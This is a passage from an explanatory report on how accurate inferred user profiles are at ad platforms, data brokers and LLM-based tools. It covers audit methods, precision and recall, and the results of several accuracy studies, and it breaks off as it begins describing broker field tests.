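# How accurate are machine-inferred user preferences, and what the errors mean for assistants that learn them

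## What systems infer about people and how the guesses are checked

User profiling means inferring what people are like and what they want from records of what they do. Advertising platforms such as Google and Facebook profile their users to choose which ads to show them. Data brokers gather information about people from other sources, add their own guesses, and sell the result. Social media feeds rank posts by what a user seems to like, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations when they respond in new ones.

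A *behavioral signal* is a recorded act, such as a click, a purchase, the time someone spent on a video or a message to a chatbot. An *inference* is a statement about a person that a system derived from such signals or from text, and that the person never made. A person's *profile* is the set of all statements a system holds about them. Companies act on profiles, so it matters how often these statements are right. This is hard to determine, partly because "accurate" has several meanings, and the same profile can be accurate in one sense but not in another.

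### From a search to an ad

Suppose Nadia, who has no children, searches Google for diapers because her sister is coming to stay with a two-year-old. Google's *Frequently asked questions* on ads and privacy describes a nearly identical search, from which Google might estimate that the user is interested in products for the category "Parents of toddlers." Google adds the category to Nadia's profile, and she sees an ad from a car seat company that asked Google to reach parents of toddlers. She can review and change such categories on a settings page, but if she never opens it, she may not learn that the category is there.

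An inference can be very simple. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2014 report *Data Brokers*, a broker might infer an interest in boating from a boating license, or an interest in technology from a subscription to *Wired*. Other methods infer a person's traits from those of a group. In an example from Google's *About demographic targeting*, Sarah visits gardening sites whose readers are mostly female, so Google may categorize her browser as "female." Nadia's browser could be categorized the same way, and the label would be correct, but it would be based on who else visits those sites. Brokers also build statistical models. According to the FTC, a broker can take the people who bought camping gear last year, work out what they have in common, and put everyone else with those traits into a segment called "Consumers Interested in Buying Camping Gear."

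Language models can infer things about people from ordinary prose. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that processes a person's exported ChatGPT history in two steps. It first extracts observations that stay close to the messages, such as that the user asked for help editing a sick-leave note. From these it derives inferences that go further, such as that the user may feel work pressure while sick. The tool gives each inference a confidence score (78% for this one) and links it to the messages behind it. The paper distinguishes inferences from *memory*, the notes that an assistant stores about a user and reuses in later conversations. For example, an assistant can remember that Nadia asked about mountain huts, but it would have to infer that she is fit and has money to spare.

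Some of the data brokers that the FTC examined kept a file on each person, while others kept only a long list of events and assembled a profile when someone ran a query.

Companies increasingly use what people do in one product to decide what to show them in another. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalize content and ads across its platforms. Meta gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and may then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) documents the matching change in Instagram's privacy policy.

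OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, past chats and memory can help select ads if the user has turned on personalization, but the answers are independent of the ads. OpenAI also predicts users' ages, partly from what time of day they use ChatGPT and what topics they discuss, and shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors.

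### Facts, interests and wants

Nadia's profile might contain "aged 45–54," "football" and "would like trail suggestions for Saturday." An auditor has to treat these three entries quite differently, even though a database stores each as a line of text.

A user's age has one right answer, which does not depend on her opinion, and she can easily supply it or prove it with a passport. An auditor only has to decide how close a guess must be, and Google's age bands (18–24, 25–34 and so on up to 65+) provide a standard: the guess is correct if it falls in the right band. Household income is harder to check because Google sorts it into bands such as "Top 10%" and "11–20%," and many people could not say which band they belong to.

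Interests come in degrees. If Nadia watches the World Cup every four years and no other match, no document can settle whether "football" is a correct label for her. She has to judge, and her answer depends on how the auditor phrases the question. In *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024), people rated each interest from one to five stars, and a rating of four or five counted as relevant. A threshold of three would have given every profile an equal or higher score with the same labels. Nobody can list all of their own interests either, so it is hard to find what a profile has missed.

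Facts and interests are also hard to separate in practice. The FTC (2024), in *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services*, pointed out that interest categories such as "newlyweds" and "baby, kids and maternity" reveal marital or parental status. "Parents of toddlers" is similarly ambiguous. Nadia is not the parent of a toddler, but the label is a rather good guess about what she is shopping for this week. An auditor has to choose one reading before asking her about the label, because the score depends on that choice.

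A want, in the sense that matters here, is what the person would have the system do now. Nadia likes hiking, but with a two-year-old in the house she may have no use for a mountain trail on Saturday. The interest is real and the suggestion is still wrong. Wants attach to a particular moment and a particular set of options, and Nadia may not have formed one until she sees the options. By the time an auditor asks, the moment has usually gone. (AI researchers often express wants as a reward function, a numerical description that assigns a value to each outcome, but the number still has to come from somewhere.)

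One way to check a guess about what a person wants is to show them the actions it leads to. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) did this with 20 participants. Each filled in a 92-item psychometric questionnaire, and a language model separately predicted the answers from the participant's own communications. For a series of scenarios, participants then ranked three responses: one based on the inferred profile, one based on their questionnaire answers, and one generic. Without the generic response, a good rating for the inferred profile might only mean that the model writes well. Monteiro and colleagues asked people to rate an inference's accuracy and usefulness separately. Nadia, for example, could agree that a statement about her health is true and still not want her assistant to bring it up.

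### How an audit works

An audit compares a profile with *ground truth*, the answer the auditor scores each inference against. In most audits this is the person's own report, which auditors can collect with a questionnaire. The profile is stored on a company's servers, and auditors have found several ways to access it.

The most direct way to check a system's guesses is to compare those shown on its settings page with people's own answers. For *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018), Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues asked paid survey participants to open the page on which Google displayed its guesses, paste the contents into a web form, and state their own age and gender. They then classed each guess as right, wrong or skipped. This method is cheap, but Tschantz and colleagues could not tell whether the displayed guesses were the ones Google used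 to target ads.

Copying interests by hand becomes impractical when a profile contains hundreds of them. Caravaca and colleagues wrote a browser extension that collected interests from the settings pages of Google, Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn and showed them in random order for participants to rate. The extension hid which platform had assigned each interest so that a participant's opinion of Facebook, for example, could not affect the star ratings. Participants rated only interests that a platform had already assigned, so the ratings could not reveal interests that every platform had missed.

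People also have legal rights to see and correct their data in some places. The FTC notes that several US states, including California and Virginia, have privacy statutes that include rights such as access to one's data and correction of errors, and the European Union's data protection regulation provides similar rights. But a company's reply can only be as complete as its own records. When the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to list the user attributes they held, some could supply only broad categories.

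An auditor can test a data broker's accuracy by becoming a customer. Brokers sell a service called data append, in which, according to the FTC, the client supplies names and addresses and the broker adds other information it holds or has derived, from age to "Diabetes Interest." An auditor who submits the names and addresses of people whose details are already known can check the broker's additions against those details.

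The last route is for researchers to build the profile themselves. Monteiro and colleagues built theirs from exported chats. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) used phone data and had users rate each inference on a five-step scale from accurate to extremely inaccurate. Such an audit measures what a method can infer, not what any company has stored.

### Precision, recall and the trouble with "accuracy"

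*Precision* is the share of the statements in a profile that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the person's real interests or attributes that the profile contains. The textbook *Introduction to Information Retrieval* defines both by counting. Call a label a true positive (TP) if it is in the profile and correct, a false positive (FP) if it is in the profile and wrong, and a false negative (FN) if it is correct but missing. Then:

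precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a platform has only ten interest labels to hand out, and that Nadia has gone through all ten with an auditor.

| Label | In the profile | True of Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | yes | yes |
| Hiking | yes | yes |
| Football | yes | no |
| Parenting | yes | no |
| Luxury cars | yes | no |
| Golf | no | no |
| Video games | no | no |
| Fishing | no | no |
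| Opera | no | no |
| Boating | no | no |

The profile contains both of Nadia's real interests, so its recall is 2/2, or 100%. Only two of its five labels are correct, so its precision is 2/5, or 40%. This profile might suit a company that wants to reach every gardener, but it would not suit an advertiser who pays to reach car buyers. If the platform deleted every label except "gardening," precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 50%.

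*Accuracy*, in its usual statistical sense, is the share of all ten yes-or-no decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a label off. The profile scores seven out of ten. A blank profile, which requires no information about Nadia, scores eight. Most labels are false of most people, so a system can score high accuracy by always answering no. *Measuring and Validating Classification Model Quality*, a set of course notes, gives the same warning for any data in which one answer is much more common than the other.

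Precision figures leave out the *base rate*, which is how common an attribute is in the population and therefore how often a random guess that someone has it would be right. If 4% of adults have a toddler, a broker that marks everyone as "no toddler" is right about 96% of people but gives its clients no way to tell who the parents are. In the same population, a list of supposed parents of toddlers that is right about one name in five has a precision of only 20%, but that is five times better than picking names at random. A list of supposed women that is 60% women has three times the precision but is only slightly better than random, because about half of adults are women. Precision figures for sex, age band and interests therefore cannot be compared without the base rate for each.

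Scores based on ten labels for one person are unstable. Nadia has two real interests, so one changed answer moves recall by dozens of percentage points. Precision also becomes less meaningful when there are only one or two actual positives, according to Google's machine-learning course. Auditors therefore combine results from many people. They can pool all the labels, in which case the people with the longest profiles dominate the result, or they can score each person and then average, which gives a profile of seven labels the same weight as one of two thousand. Caravaca and colleagues calculated the results both ways.

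### Silence, confidence and evidence

*Coverage* is the share of people or cases for which a system makes a guess. Google, for example, labels people "Unknown" when it has not identified their age or gender. If a system guesses the ages of 400 people out of 1,000 and gets 360 right, its accuracy could truthfully be reported as 90% of the people it guessed about or 36% of everyone.

Some systems give a confidence level with each guess, and *calibration* is how well those levels match the results. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the guesses made with 80% confidence are right. To check the 78% attached to the sick-leave inference, an auditor would have to collect many guesses at about that level and count how many were right. A system can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between people, for example by giving everyone a 50% chance of being a woman in a population that is half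 female.

*Groundedness* is whether the record from which the system drew a statement supports it. In one test in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a language model gets three facts about a user, performs a task for that user, and then sorts every personal claim in its response into one of four categories: it restates the facts, follows from them in one natural step, rests on a stereotype about a group or occupation, or has no support at all. A true statement can be ungrounded. "Female" is true of Nadia, but if the system guessed it from the readership of gardening blogs, its evidence is about a group. A grounded statement can also be false. If Nadia pastes in a message from her sister and asks for help with a reply, a note that the user dreads going back to work may have support in the text but describe her sister. An auditor can check groundedness from the chat log alone, but usually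 needs Nadia to learn whether a statement is true.

People's own answers are an imperfect check on the profiles inferred about them. People misstate their age, tire after the hundredth label, or agree with a vague description because it sounds flattering. Those who sign up for audits may also be unusual. Tschantz and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, an online job site, and warned that these workers may visit many pages only because a task requires it, which makes the data behind their profiles less reliable. People can also fail to notice their own habits. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues said the tool had brought up things "I wouldn't have been aware of" from reading the chat logs. When someone rejects a label that their behavior seems to support, either the person or the label could be wrong, and researchers disagree about which to trust.

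## Profiles kept by advertising platforms

Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter (now X) keep a list of attributes and interests for each user, which advertisers use to choose an audience. Several research groups have asked people to check their own entries. Google usually had the age and gender of logged-in users right. Interests were much less accurate. In the largest comparison, people on each platform rated fewer than half of their listed interests as relevant.

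### How a label gets into a profile

Users supply some profile entries themselves. They can give Google a birth date and gender when they open an account, and LinkedIn members list their own skills. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) explain in *Into the Unknown* that the demographic labels platforms offer to advertisers mix such declared facts with guesses from browsing. This complicates audits, because a platform that repeats a birth date the user typed in scores the same as one that inferred it correctly.

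Other entries come from what people do on the platform. According to Caravaca and colleagues, Facebook tracks which pages a user follows and which posts they like, share or comment on, and its mobile app can supply their location. Google can draw on searches, YouTube, Maps, the Chrome browser and Android phones. Twitter assigned users interests from a list of 374 general ones, along with keywords, which could be almost any term. It added a keyword to a profile once the user had interacted with a tweet that contained it.

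Platforms also track people on other websites. Many sites load code from Google or Facebook, for example to count visitors or display a "like" button, and the company that supplies the code can see that a particular browser opened the page. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) cites measurements that found Google's code on more than 80% of web domains. One company might infer an interest in tennis from a visit to a tennis site, while another might infer an interest in sports. Facebook's list of advertisers a user had "interacted with" could include companies whose sites the user had never visited, because a company could get on the list just by uploading a customer list with the user's name and contact details.

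Platforms do not publish the rules they use to turn user data into labels, and the rules may not be consistent. Bashir and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on BlueKai, a data broker owned by Oracle, in which identical browsing histories sometimes produced different profiles.

### What the settings page shows

Outsiders know about these profiles mostly from the pages where platforms let users view and edit them. Google's page was called Ad Settings until 2022, when My Ad Center replaced it. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) describes a separate page, My Activity, which lists a user's searches, videos and map lookups. Ad Settings did not explain when or why Google had assigned an interest. Nadia could have found "Parents of toddlers" on one page and her search for diapers on the other, but she would have had to connect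 them herself. Facebook did give brief reasons, such as that the user had liked a page or clicked on an ad.

People can also request a copy of their data, but the copy does not always include the inferences. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) compared the files that three video platforms supply under European law. The files from TikTok and Instagram listed the user's inferred interests, but YouTube's did not.

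Sensitive interests may be missing too. For *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (2023), Reitinger, Wen and colleagues had 158 people in the US use a browser extension for a week in late 2022. The extension saved a copy of their Ad Settings page after every fifth web page they visited, and a model inside it inferred their interests from the web pages. Sensitive topics made up 12% of the distinct interests that the extension inferred across all participants, but only 3% of those that Google displayed. Google had trackers on sites in every sensitive category, but the researchers could not tell whether it declined to label people in this way or used the labels and left them off the page. Bashir and colleagues suspect that platforms display most of what they infer, because users would otherwise notice the gaps.

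The pages also give every interest the same weight, even though a platform may know that some of its guesses are better than others. According to Caravaca and colleagues, the ads a platform delivers tend to rely on the better guesses.

Platforms also explain individual ads through a notice usually titled "Why am I seeing this ad?" The European Union's Digital Services Act requires such explanations. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 48,511 of these explanations from users in Germany. Facebook and Instagram gave fairly detailed reasons. YouTube's were mostly generic, and experiments showed that it left out some of the criteria behind an ad. X sometimes told users that the reason was not available. None of the platforms was specific about where its data came from.

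Few people look at their advertising profiles. In the study by Bashir and colleagues, between 72% and 91% of participants, depending on the country and platform, had never opened Google's or Facebook's settings page, and many did not know the pages existed. Most errors therefore stay in the profile unless the platform removes them.

### Age and gender

Tschantz and colleagues ran their survey on October 29, 2014, but published the results in 2018. Of the 501 people who finished it, 481 supplied usable data, of whom 397 were logged into a Google account and 84 were not. At the time, Google's page showed two guesses each for gender and age. One came from Google's own services, such as search, and the other from its ad network across the web.

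The paper reports the share of participants Google got right, got wrong or skipped. The last column below gives the share it got right among those it didn't skip. For the sex of logged-in users across the web, for example, that is 74 / (74 + 8), or 90%.

| Guess | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Right, among guesses made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, Google services, logged in | 66% | 5% | 29% | 93% |
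| Sex, across the web, logged in | 74% | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| Sex, across the web, logged out | 21% | 5% | 74% | 81% |
| Age, Google services, logged in | 67% | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| Age, across the web, logged in | 65% | 16% | 18% | 80% |
| Age, across the web, logged out | 11% | 11% | 79% | 50% |

For its own services, Google made no guesses at all about people who were logged out.

The figures for logged-in users are well above the base rates. Guessing that everyone in this group was male would have been right 60% of the time, and guessing that everyone was between 25 and 34 would have been right 47% of the time. But some of these users had probably told Google their age and gender, so the figures do not show how much Google could work out from behavior.

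The logged-out users are a better test of that, and Google did poorly on them. It guessed the ages of only 18 and got half right. Since 49% of all logged-out participants were between 25 and 34, Google could have done about as well by putting everyone in that age band. Eighteen guesses are too few to support a firm conclusion, and nobody can repeat the test because Google later closed the page to people who were not logged in.

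Eight years later, Reitinger and colleagues found that Google had the right gender for 95% of the people it labeled and the right age band for 89%. These figures are only slightly higher than the earlier study's, which were 90–93% for gender and 80–88% for age among the people Google labeled. Reitinger and colleagues describe the difference as much larger, because they read the earlier study as never putting accuracy above about 75%. They and Bashir and colleagues both misread that study's 74%, which was the share of all logged-in participants, labeled or not, whom Google got right.

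Coverage changed more. In 2014 Google displayed a gender for 71% to 82% of logged-in participants, and in 2022 it did so for 97%. The comparison slightly favors the later figure because Reitinger and colleagues left out 42 people whose settings page yielded no data.

Errors were also more common in some groups than in others. Google misjudged the age of 8 of the 29 participants aged 18 to 24, and judged all 8 to be older than they were. It assigned the wrong gender to all four non-binary participants whom it labeled, because its only gender categories are male and female. In 2014, Google's services had identified the correct age band for only one of nine logged-in participants aged 65 or over. In 2022, Google was right about the age of all 13 participants aged 55 to 64. Both of these groups are too small to conclude much about older users in general.

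### Family, home and work

By the time Caravaca and colleagues did their study, published in 2024, Google's page listed many more attributes, including whether a person had children, owned a home or worked for a large company. The 154 participants marked each one as correct or incorrect.

| Attribute | Participants labeled (of 154) | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 126 | 94% |
| Language | 12 | 92% |
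| Education status | 8 | 88% |
| Age | 135 | 84% |
| Parental status | 123 | 73% |
| Education | 92 | 68% |
| Home ownership | 116 | 66% |
| Household income | 11 | 64% |
| Relationships | 117 | 62% |
| Job industry | 76 | 59% |
| Company size | 96 | 58% |

Google was most accurate on gender and fairly accurate on age, both of which people often provide themselves. The figures for language, education status and income come from about a dozen people or fewer.

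Google's result for job industry is probably better than its result for home ownership, even though the home ownership score is higher. A person can work in any of a long list of industries, so 59% is hard to reach by luck. Home ownership has only two options, homeowner and renter, so a coin toss would be right half the time. Guessing "renter" every time could have done even better, because about three-quarters of the participants were 35 or younger. If two-thirds of all participants rented, that guess would have scored 66%. Guessing that nobody had children could also have scored well, since many people of that age have none. The paper does not report how many participants were renters or parents, so it is impossible to tell how much Google had learned about them.

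However, Google named an industry for only about half of the participants. It named the correct one for 45 of 154 people, or 29%.

### Interests: large profiles, little agreement

Bashir and colleagues recruited 220 people in the first half of 2018. Of these, 82 were students at a university in Pakistan and 138 were Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A browser extension collected their profiles from Google, Facebook, BlueKai and the Nielsen-owned data broker eXelate.

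Facebook's profiles listed an average of 524 interests per person, compared with 422 for BlueKai, 42 for Google and 9 for eXelate. Facebook also listed an average of 81 advertisers per person. Its interests ranged from broad ones such as "Education" to narrow ones such as "Steak sauce."

Ad blockers, private browsing and regularly deleting cookies made almost no measurable difference to the size of people's profiles. The only privacy measure consistently associated with smaller profiles was Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to follow the user. People who had turned it on had somewhat smaller profiles, even though Google and Facebook ignored the request. The researchers suspect that these people also protected themselves in some way the survey missed.

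The services used different wording for similar interests. One might use the label "Real Estate" and another "Property." To compare the profiles, three people sorted every interest by hand into 465 categories from an old web directory. For each participant and each pair of services, the researchers then calculated what share of one profile's categories also appeared in the other. The median share was 25% or less for most pairs, but Facebook's profiles included a median of 59% to 76% of the categories in the other services' profiles.

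Profiles with low overlap could both be accurate, because Google records a person's searches and Facebook records which pages they like, and these may reflect different interests. But if most of the entries are correct, at least one service is missing many of the person's interests, so its recall is low. Facebook's high overlap is not much evidence of quality, because a profile of 200 categories chosen at random from the 465 would on average cover 43% of any other profile.

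Participants then rated their interest in 20 random entries from their Google, Facebook and eXelate profiles on a five-point scale. The ratings excluded BlueKai because it displayed its interests as images, which the extension could not turn into questions in time. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of the entries, and this share was about the same for all three services and both groups of participants. Among the Americans, 17% said they had edited their Google or Facebook interests, but the profiles of those who had were no more relevant than anyone else's.

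Bashir and colleagues tested whether people are good judges of what interests them by asking about ads as well as interests. When people remembered an ad related to an interest they had rated as irrelevant, they tended to find the ad irrelevant too. This counts against an objection advertisers could raise, that someone may not think of themselves as interested in cars until they see an ad for the right one. However, the result depends on which ads people remember, and they may forget an ad that changed their mind.

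### Interests: the largest comparison

Caravaca and colleagues collected 45,310 ratings from 154 participants, who came from 25 countries through Prolific. The typical participant had 543 interests across the four platforms, but one had 7 and another had 2,146. The researchers asked each person to rate at least 200 interests, if they had that many, and the median participant rated 276.

Because the task is dull, the extension mixed in nonsense strings such as "Dmxpchtn qm 14," and the researchers rejected participants who rated them highly. The extension also paused for a few seconds when someone clicked too fast to be reading. Participants sped up at first and then kept a steady pace, so they showed no obvious sign of tiring.

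The researchers also built their own simple profile of each person for comparison. They used a model built into Chrome to assign up to three topics, such as news or games, to each website the person had visited in the past two months. The profile consisted of the 25 most frequent topics.

| Source | Median interests per person | 1 star | 1 or 2 stars | 4 or 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing topics | 25 (fixed) | 19.4% | 34.2% | 46.7% |
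| LinkedIn | 67 | 21.1% | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Google | 43 | 23.6% | 39.5% | 40.1% |
| Facebook | 317 | 29.5% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| Twitter | 230 | 36.1% | 48.4% | 36.7% |

If four or five stars means "relevant," no platform's interests were rated relevant half the time, and the simple list of browsing topics scored higher than all of them. But when the researchers averaged the ratings for each person instead of pooling them, 23% of people gave their LinkedIn interests an average of four stars or more, compared with 18% for the browsing topics, 12% for Google, 10% for Facebook and 9% for Twitter.

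Caravaca and colleagues conclude that platforms assign far too many interests, and they recommend a limit of 25, chosen from popular ones. The case for a limit rests partly on the finding that, on Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter, people who rated more interests found a larger share of them irrelevant. A plausible explanation is that a platform starts with its best-supported guesses and then adds weaker ones. But profile size can't be the only cause of the errors, because Google's profiles were about a seventh the size of Facebook's and scored only slightly better.

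The advice to stick to popular interests is less convincing. The interests that people rated highly did tend to have larger audiences, by a factor of ten or more on Twitter, but a popular interest is more likely to fit anyone, even if it is assigned at random. A platform that labeled everyone "music" and "food" would have high precision without distinguishing one person from another. The browsing topics also benefit from this, because they are broader than most of the interests on Facebook or Twitter. A good test would have been to ask every participant to rate the same 25 popular topics, but the paper does not include one.

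A short list also leaves out many relevant interests. At the rates in the table, a typical Facebook profile contains roughly 120 relevant interests and 140 irrelevant ones, while the browsing list contains about 12 relevant topics. The better choice depends on whether recall or precision matters more to the advertiser, but neither this study nor the one by Bashir and colleagues measured recall.

The researchers identified 188 cases in which an interest from a person's browsing list also appeared in one of their platform profiles. People rated these interests much more highly than the platforms' other interests. This suggests that a platform could find its better guesses by looking for interests that two different methods infer, since these are more likely to be real. However, some of the 188 were probably also broad topics that suit almost everyone.

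Errors matter more when advertisers require people to have several interests at once, as Facebook and LinkedIn allow. If each label had a 39% chance of being relevant, and the errors were independent, only about 15% of an audience selected for two interests would really have both. Errors are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much higher. On Twitter, adding a second interest made the audience larger, because a person needed only one of the two.

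### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Two of these studies and a third give very different impressions of how accurate Facebook's interest profiles are. Bashir and colleagues found strong interest in 27% of entries, with no clear difference between services. Caravaca and colleagues found that 38.6% of Facebook's interests were relevant. Marketing Brew's *Facebook's interest targeting is inaccurate about 30% of the time, study finds* (2022) reports a North Carolina State University study of 146 participants, in which 29% of the interests were wrong and 71% were right.

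Much of the spread in these figures could come from where each study set the cutoff for relevance, so they are weak evidence that Facebook improved until 2022 and then got worse. The ratings collected by Caravaca and colleagues give 38.6% if relevance starts at four stars, 55.6% at three and 70.5% at two. The last figure is almost the same as the one from North Carolina.

The studies also chose interests differently. Bashir and colleagues drew 20 at random, with no more than 12 from any one service. Caravaca and colleagues started with interests that had appeared in delivered ads. Participants tended to rate those more highly, so the shares in the table may be slightly too favorable for participants who stopped before the end.

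The studies also had different kinds of participants, and none of the samples closely resembled the general public. Tschantz and colleagues recruited Mechanical Turk workers in 2014. Only 5% of Bashir and colleagues' participants were 45 or older, and Caravaca and colleagues' sample had nobody over 55 and twice as many men as women. The results could be quite different for groups such as retired people, who may use these platforms differently.

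The ranking of the four platforms in the study by Caravaca and colleagues is more reliable, because participants used one scale and did not know which platform had assigned an interest. But only about five percentage points separate LinkedIn from Twitter, and not everyone had an account on all four. All of these figures describe the platforms as they were when the researchers collected the data. Google has since replaced its settings page, Twitter has changed its owner and name, and all the companies may have changed their methods.

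### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer measurements of this kind are scarce. Corpus and Koenecke note that platforms do not publish estimates of their own accuracy, and the outside audits they cite date from 2018 to 2022. Recent audits have mostly examined which ads people see and how platforms explain those ads.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used six fake TikTok accounts, each with an age group (minor or adult) and an interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). The accounts encountered 7,095 videos over ten days. The adult fitness account received 301 formal ads, and the corresponding minor's account received none. Because the researchers had chosen each account's interest, they could count how often an ad matched it. However, the study measured what TikTok delivered to the accounts, not whether its stored labels were correct, and a fake user cannot check a profile for accuracy.

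Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency knew users' gender only from Google's labels. In a campaign designed to maximize clicks, about 55% of the ad views among users labeled male or female went to those labeled male. Google labeled many other users "unknown," so the researchers simulated different mixes of men and women among them to test whether the imbalance held. It held under most assumptions and was greater if the unknown users were mostly men.

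Users whom a platform labels as unknown are a problem for accuracy figures in general. Earlier research that Corpus and Koenecke cite suggests that these users are more likely to be non-binary or to be poor, because people with little money tend to leave fewer traces online. An audit that scores only the guesses a platform makes will therefore describe the people who are easiest to profile. Corpus and Koenecke also point out that LinkedIn and Amazon, unlike Google, do not explicitly mark missing labels.

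The labels may also matter less than they used to. Benzaamia and colleagues describe a shift toward advertisers letting the platform's AI choose the audience, based on whatever attributes and behavior best predict a response. Such an advertiser may never select "Parents of toddlers". Nadia could remove the label from her settings page and still see the car seat ad, because the system had learned that people who search for diapers often click on it.

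## Profiles sold by data brokers

Google and Facebook can observe people using their services, but data brokers such as Acxiom and Experian usually have to rely on other organizations' records. Brokers' profiles seem less accurate than the platforms' own labels. In one study, people rated 41% of the attributes brokers supplied about them "not at all accurate," compared with 25% of Facebook's own. Errors are also more common for people who are poor, young or from ethnic minorities.

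### How a broker builds a segment

A data broker that wants to sell an audience called "Parents of toddlers" starts by collecting records. *What do they know about me* (Rao, Schaub and Sadeh, 2015) lists public sources such as voter registrations, property deeds and bankruptcy filings, and private ones such as surveys, store purchases and website visits. Many of the online records depend on cookies, small files that let a company recognize a browser it has seen before.

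The broker then has to work out which records belong to the same person, which is called record matching. Nadia might appear as a name and address in a store's loyalty program, an email address at an online shop and a cookie on her laptop. If the online shop also has her home address, the broker can connect the email to the loyalty card, and if she signs in to the shop on her laptop, it can connect the cookie too. When brokers supplied data to Facebook, the companies matched their records using hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from details such as a phone number or email address. The same phone number always produces the same code, so the companies could compare codes to find the people they had in common.

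Next, the broker predicts what the records leave out. For example, it might guess someone's age from their visits to retirement websites (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*).

Finally, the broker offers the segment on a data management platform, which gathers labels from many brokers and typically updates them every day or two. An advertiser's buying software looks for browsers with the right label and buys ad space on the pages they open. The advertiser pays the broker a fixed price per thousand ads, but doesn't learn what evidence put any particular person in the segment.

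### How a correct fact reaches the wrong person

Suppose Nadia lends her loyalty card to a neighbor, who buys diapers for his daughter. The store records the purchase correctly, and the broker correctly guesses that the buyer has a small child. But the card is Nadia's, so her profile lists her as the parent. Rao and colleagues mention this kind of mix-up, along with browsing from a friend's account and buying things for an employer.

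Families often share a computer, and everyone in an apartment building may share an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. People also move, and a broker with an old address may attach their records to the next tenant. Some brokers indicate how sure they are of a match. Experian, for example, distinguished between matches to a person, a household and a geographic area. A client that accepts household matches may get one family member's details under another's name.

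These errors can build up when a broker needs several matches in a row. *Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025), by Truthset, a company that checks the accuracy of advertising data, gives an example from television advertising. Truthset had found that 51% of links between email and postal addresses were correct, and that demographic labels were correct 43% of the time. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 22% of ads (0.51 × 0.43) would reach the intended audience, even if every television's IP address led to the right household.

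In a 2025 study co-sponsored by the Coalition for Innovative Media Measurement (CIMM), an industry group, Truthset compared nearly one billion IP records from six data providers with the household records of two internet providers and a television distributor. On average, links from an IP address to a postal address were right 13% of the time, and links to an email address 16% of the time. Digiday later reported error rates of 87% and 84% from Truthset, but these are the same results, not independent confirmation.

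Multiplying the accuracy of each step is valid only if the errors are independent and a wrong match always produces a wrong label. But if a broker confuses Nadia with a stranger, the label "female" still has about an even chance of being right, so the method works better for rare attributes than for common ones. Truthset also has a commercial interest in these findings, as PPC Land's *IP-based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times, Adstra study finds* points out. The internet providers' records are a strong check on the IP results, but those results don't apply to brokers that match people by name or phone number.

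### What people find in their own profiles

Rao and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students who had looked at their profiles from the broker BlueKai, Google or Yahoo. All the profiles contained errors. One student's profile consistently described her as rich, with an income above $350,000 and an American Express card. She was unconcerned until she found a correct entry about over-the-counter medicine. The researchers also surveyed 100 people online, 51 of whom described what they found in their profiles. Of these, 23 reported errors, nine had empty profiles and three said their profiles were accurate. The abstract's figure of "as much as 80% inaccuracy" seems to come from one participant's comment rather than a measurement.

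A larger study, *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), used Facebook's partnerships with brokers, which ended in October 2018. In the US, Facebook let advertisers target people by 507 broker attributes but did not show users which of these they had. To find out, the researchers bought a separate ad for each attribute, which Facebook would show only to participants who had it. Each ad contained a code number, and a browser extension recorded the codes each participant saw. The 183 participants then rated a random selection of their broker attributes, mixed with attributes from Facebook's own profiles, without knowing which came from brokers.

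Participants rated 40.5% of the 1,432 broker attributes "not at all accurate" and 40.6% "completely accurate." For Facebook's own attributes, the figures were 25.3% and 51.7%. The comparison is fairly good because the same people rated both on the same scale. However, many of Facebook's labels were interests, which can be partly true, while a broker's label for the make of someone's car is either right or wrong.

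Accuracy varied by subject. Participants rated 26% of attributes about their purchases "not at all accurate," compared with 61% of those about vehicles and 67% of those about the size or industry of their employer. The researchers suggest that brokers know more about purchases because they can track them directly through loyalty cards. In one of the worst errors, a broker classified an unemployed student as a top executive.

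The median participant rated about 40% of their broker attributes "not at all accurate," and more than 90% of those with broker data had at least one such error. This pattern counts against wholesale mix-ups as the main cause, because giving people a stranger's entire file would make some profiles almost entirely wrong and leave others almost entirely right. Smaller mix-ups could still contribute, since a borrowed card or shared laptop would add a few wrong facts to an otherwise correct profile.

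### Three field tests

Neumann and colleagues tested more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers without asking people to judge the labels. In the first of their three tests, in early 2016, six companies that operate ad-buying software each ran a charity campaign in Australia. Each had to show 100,000 ads to men aged 25 to 54, and could choose its own websites and broker data. Nielsen, which measures audiences, used its own panel and data from Facebook to check who had seen the ads.

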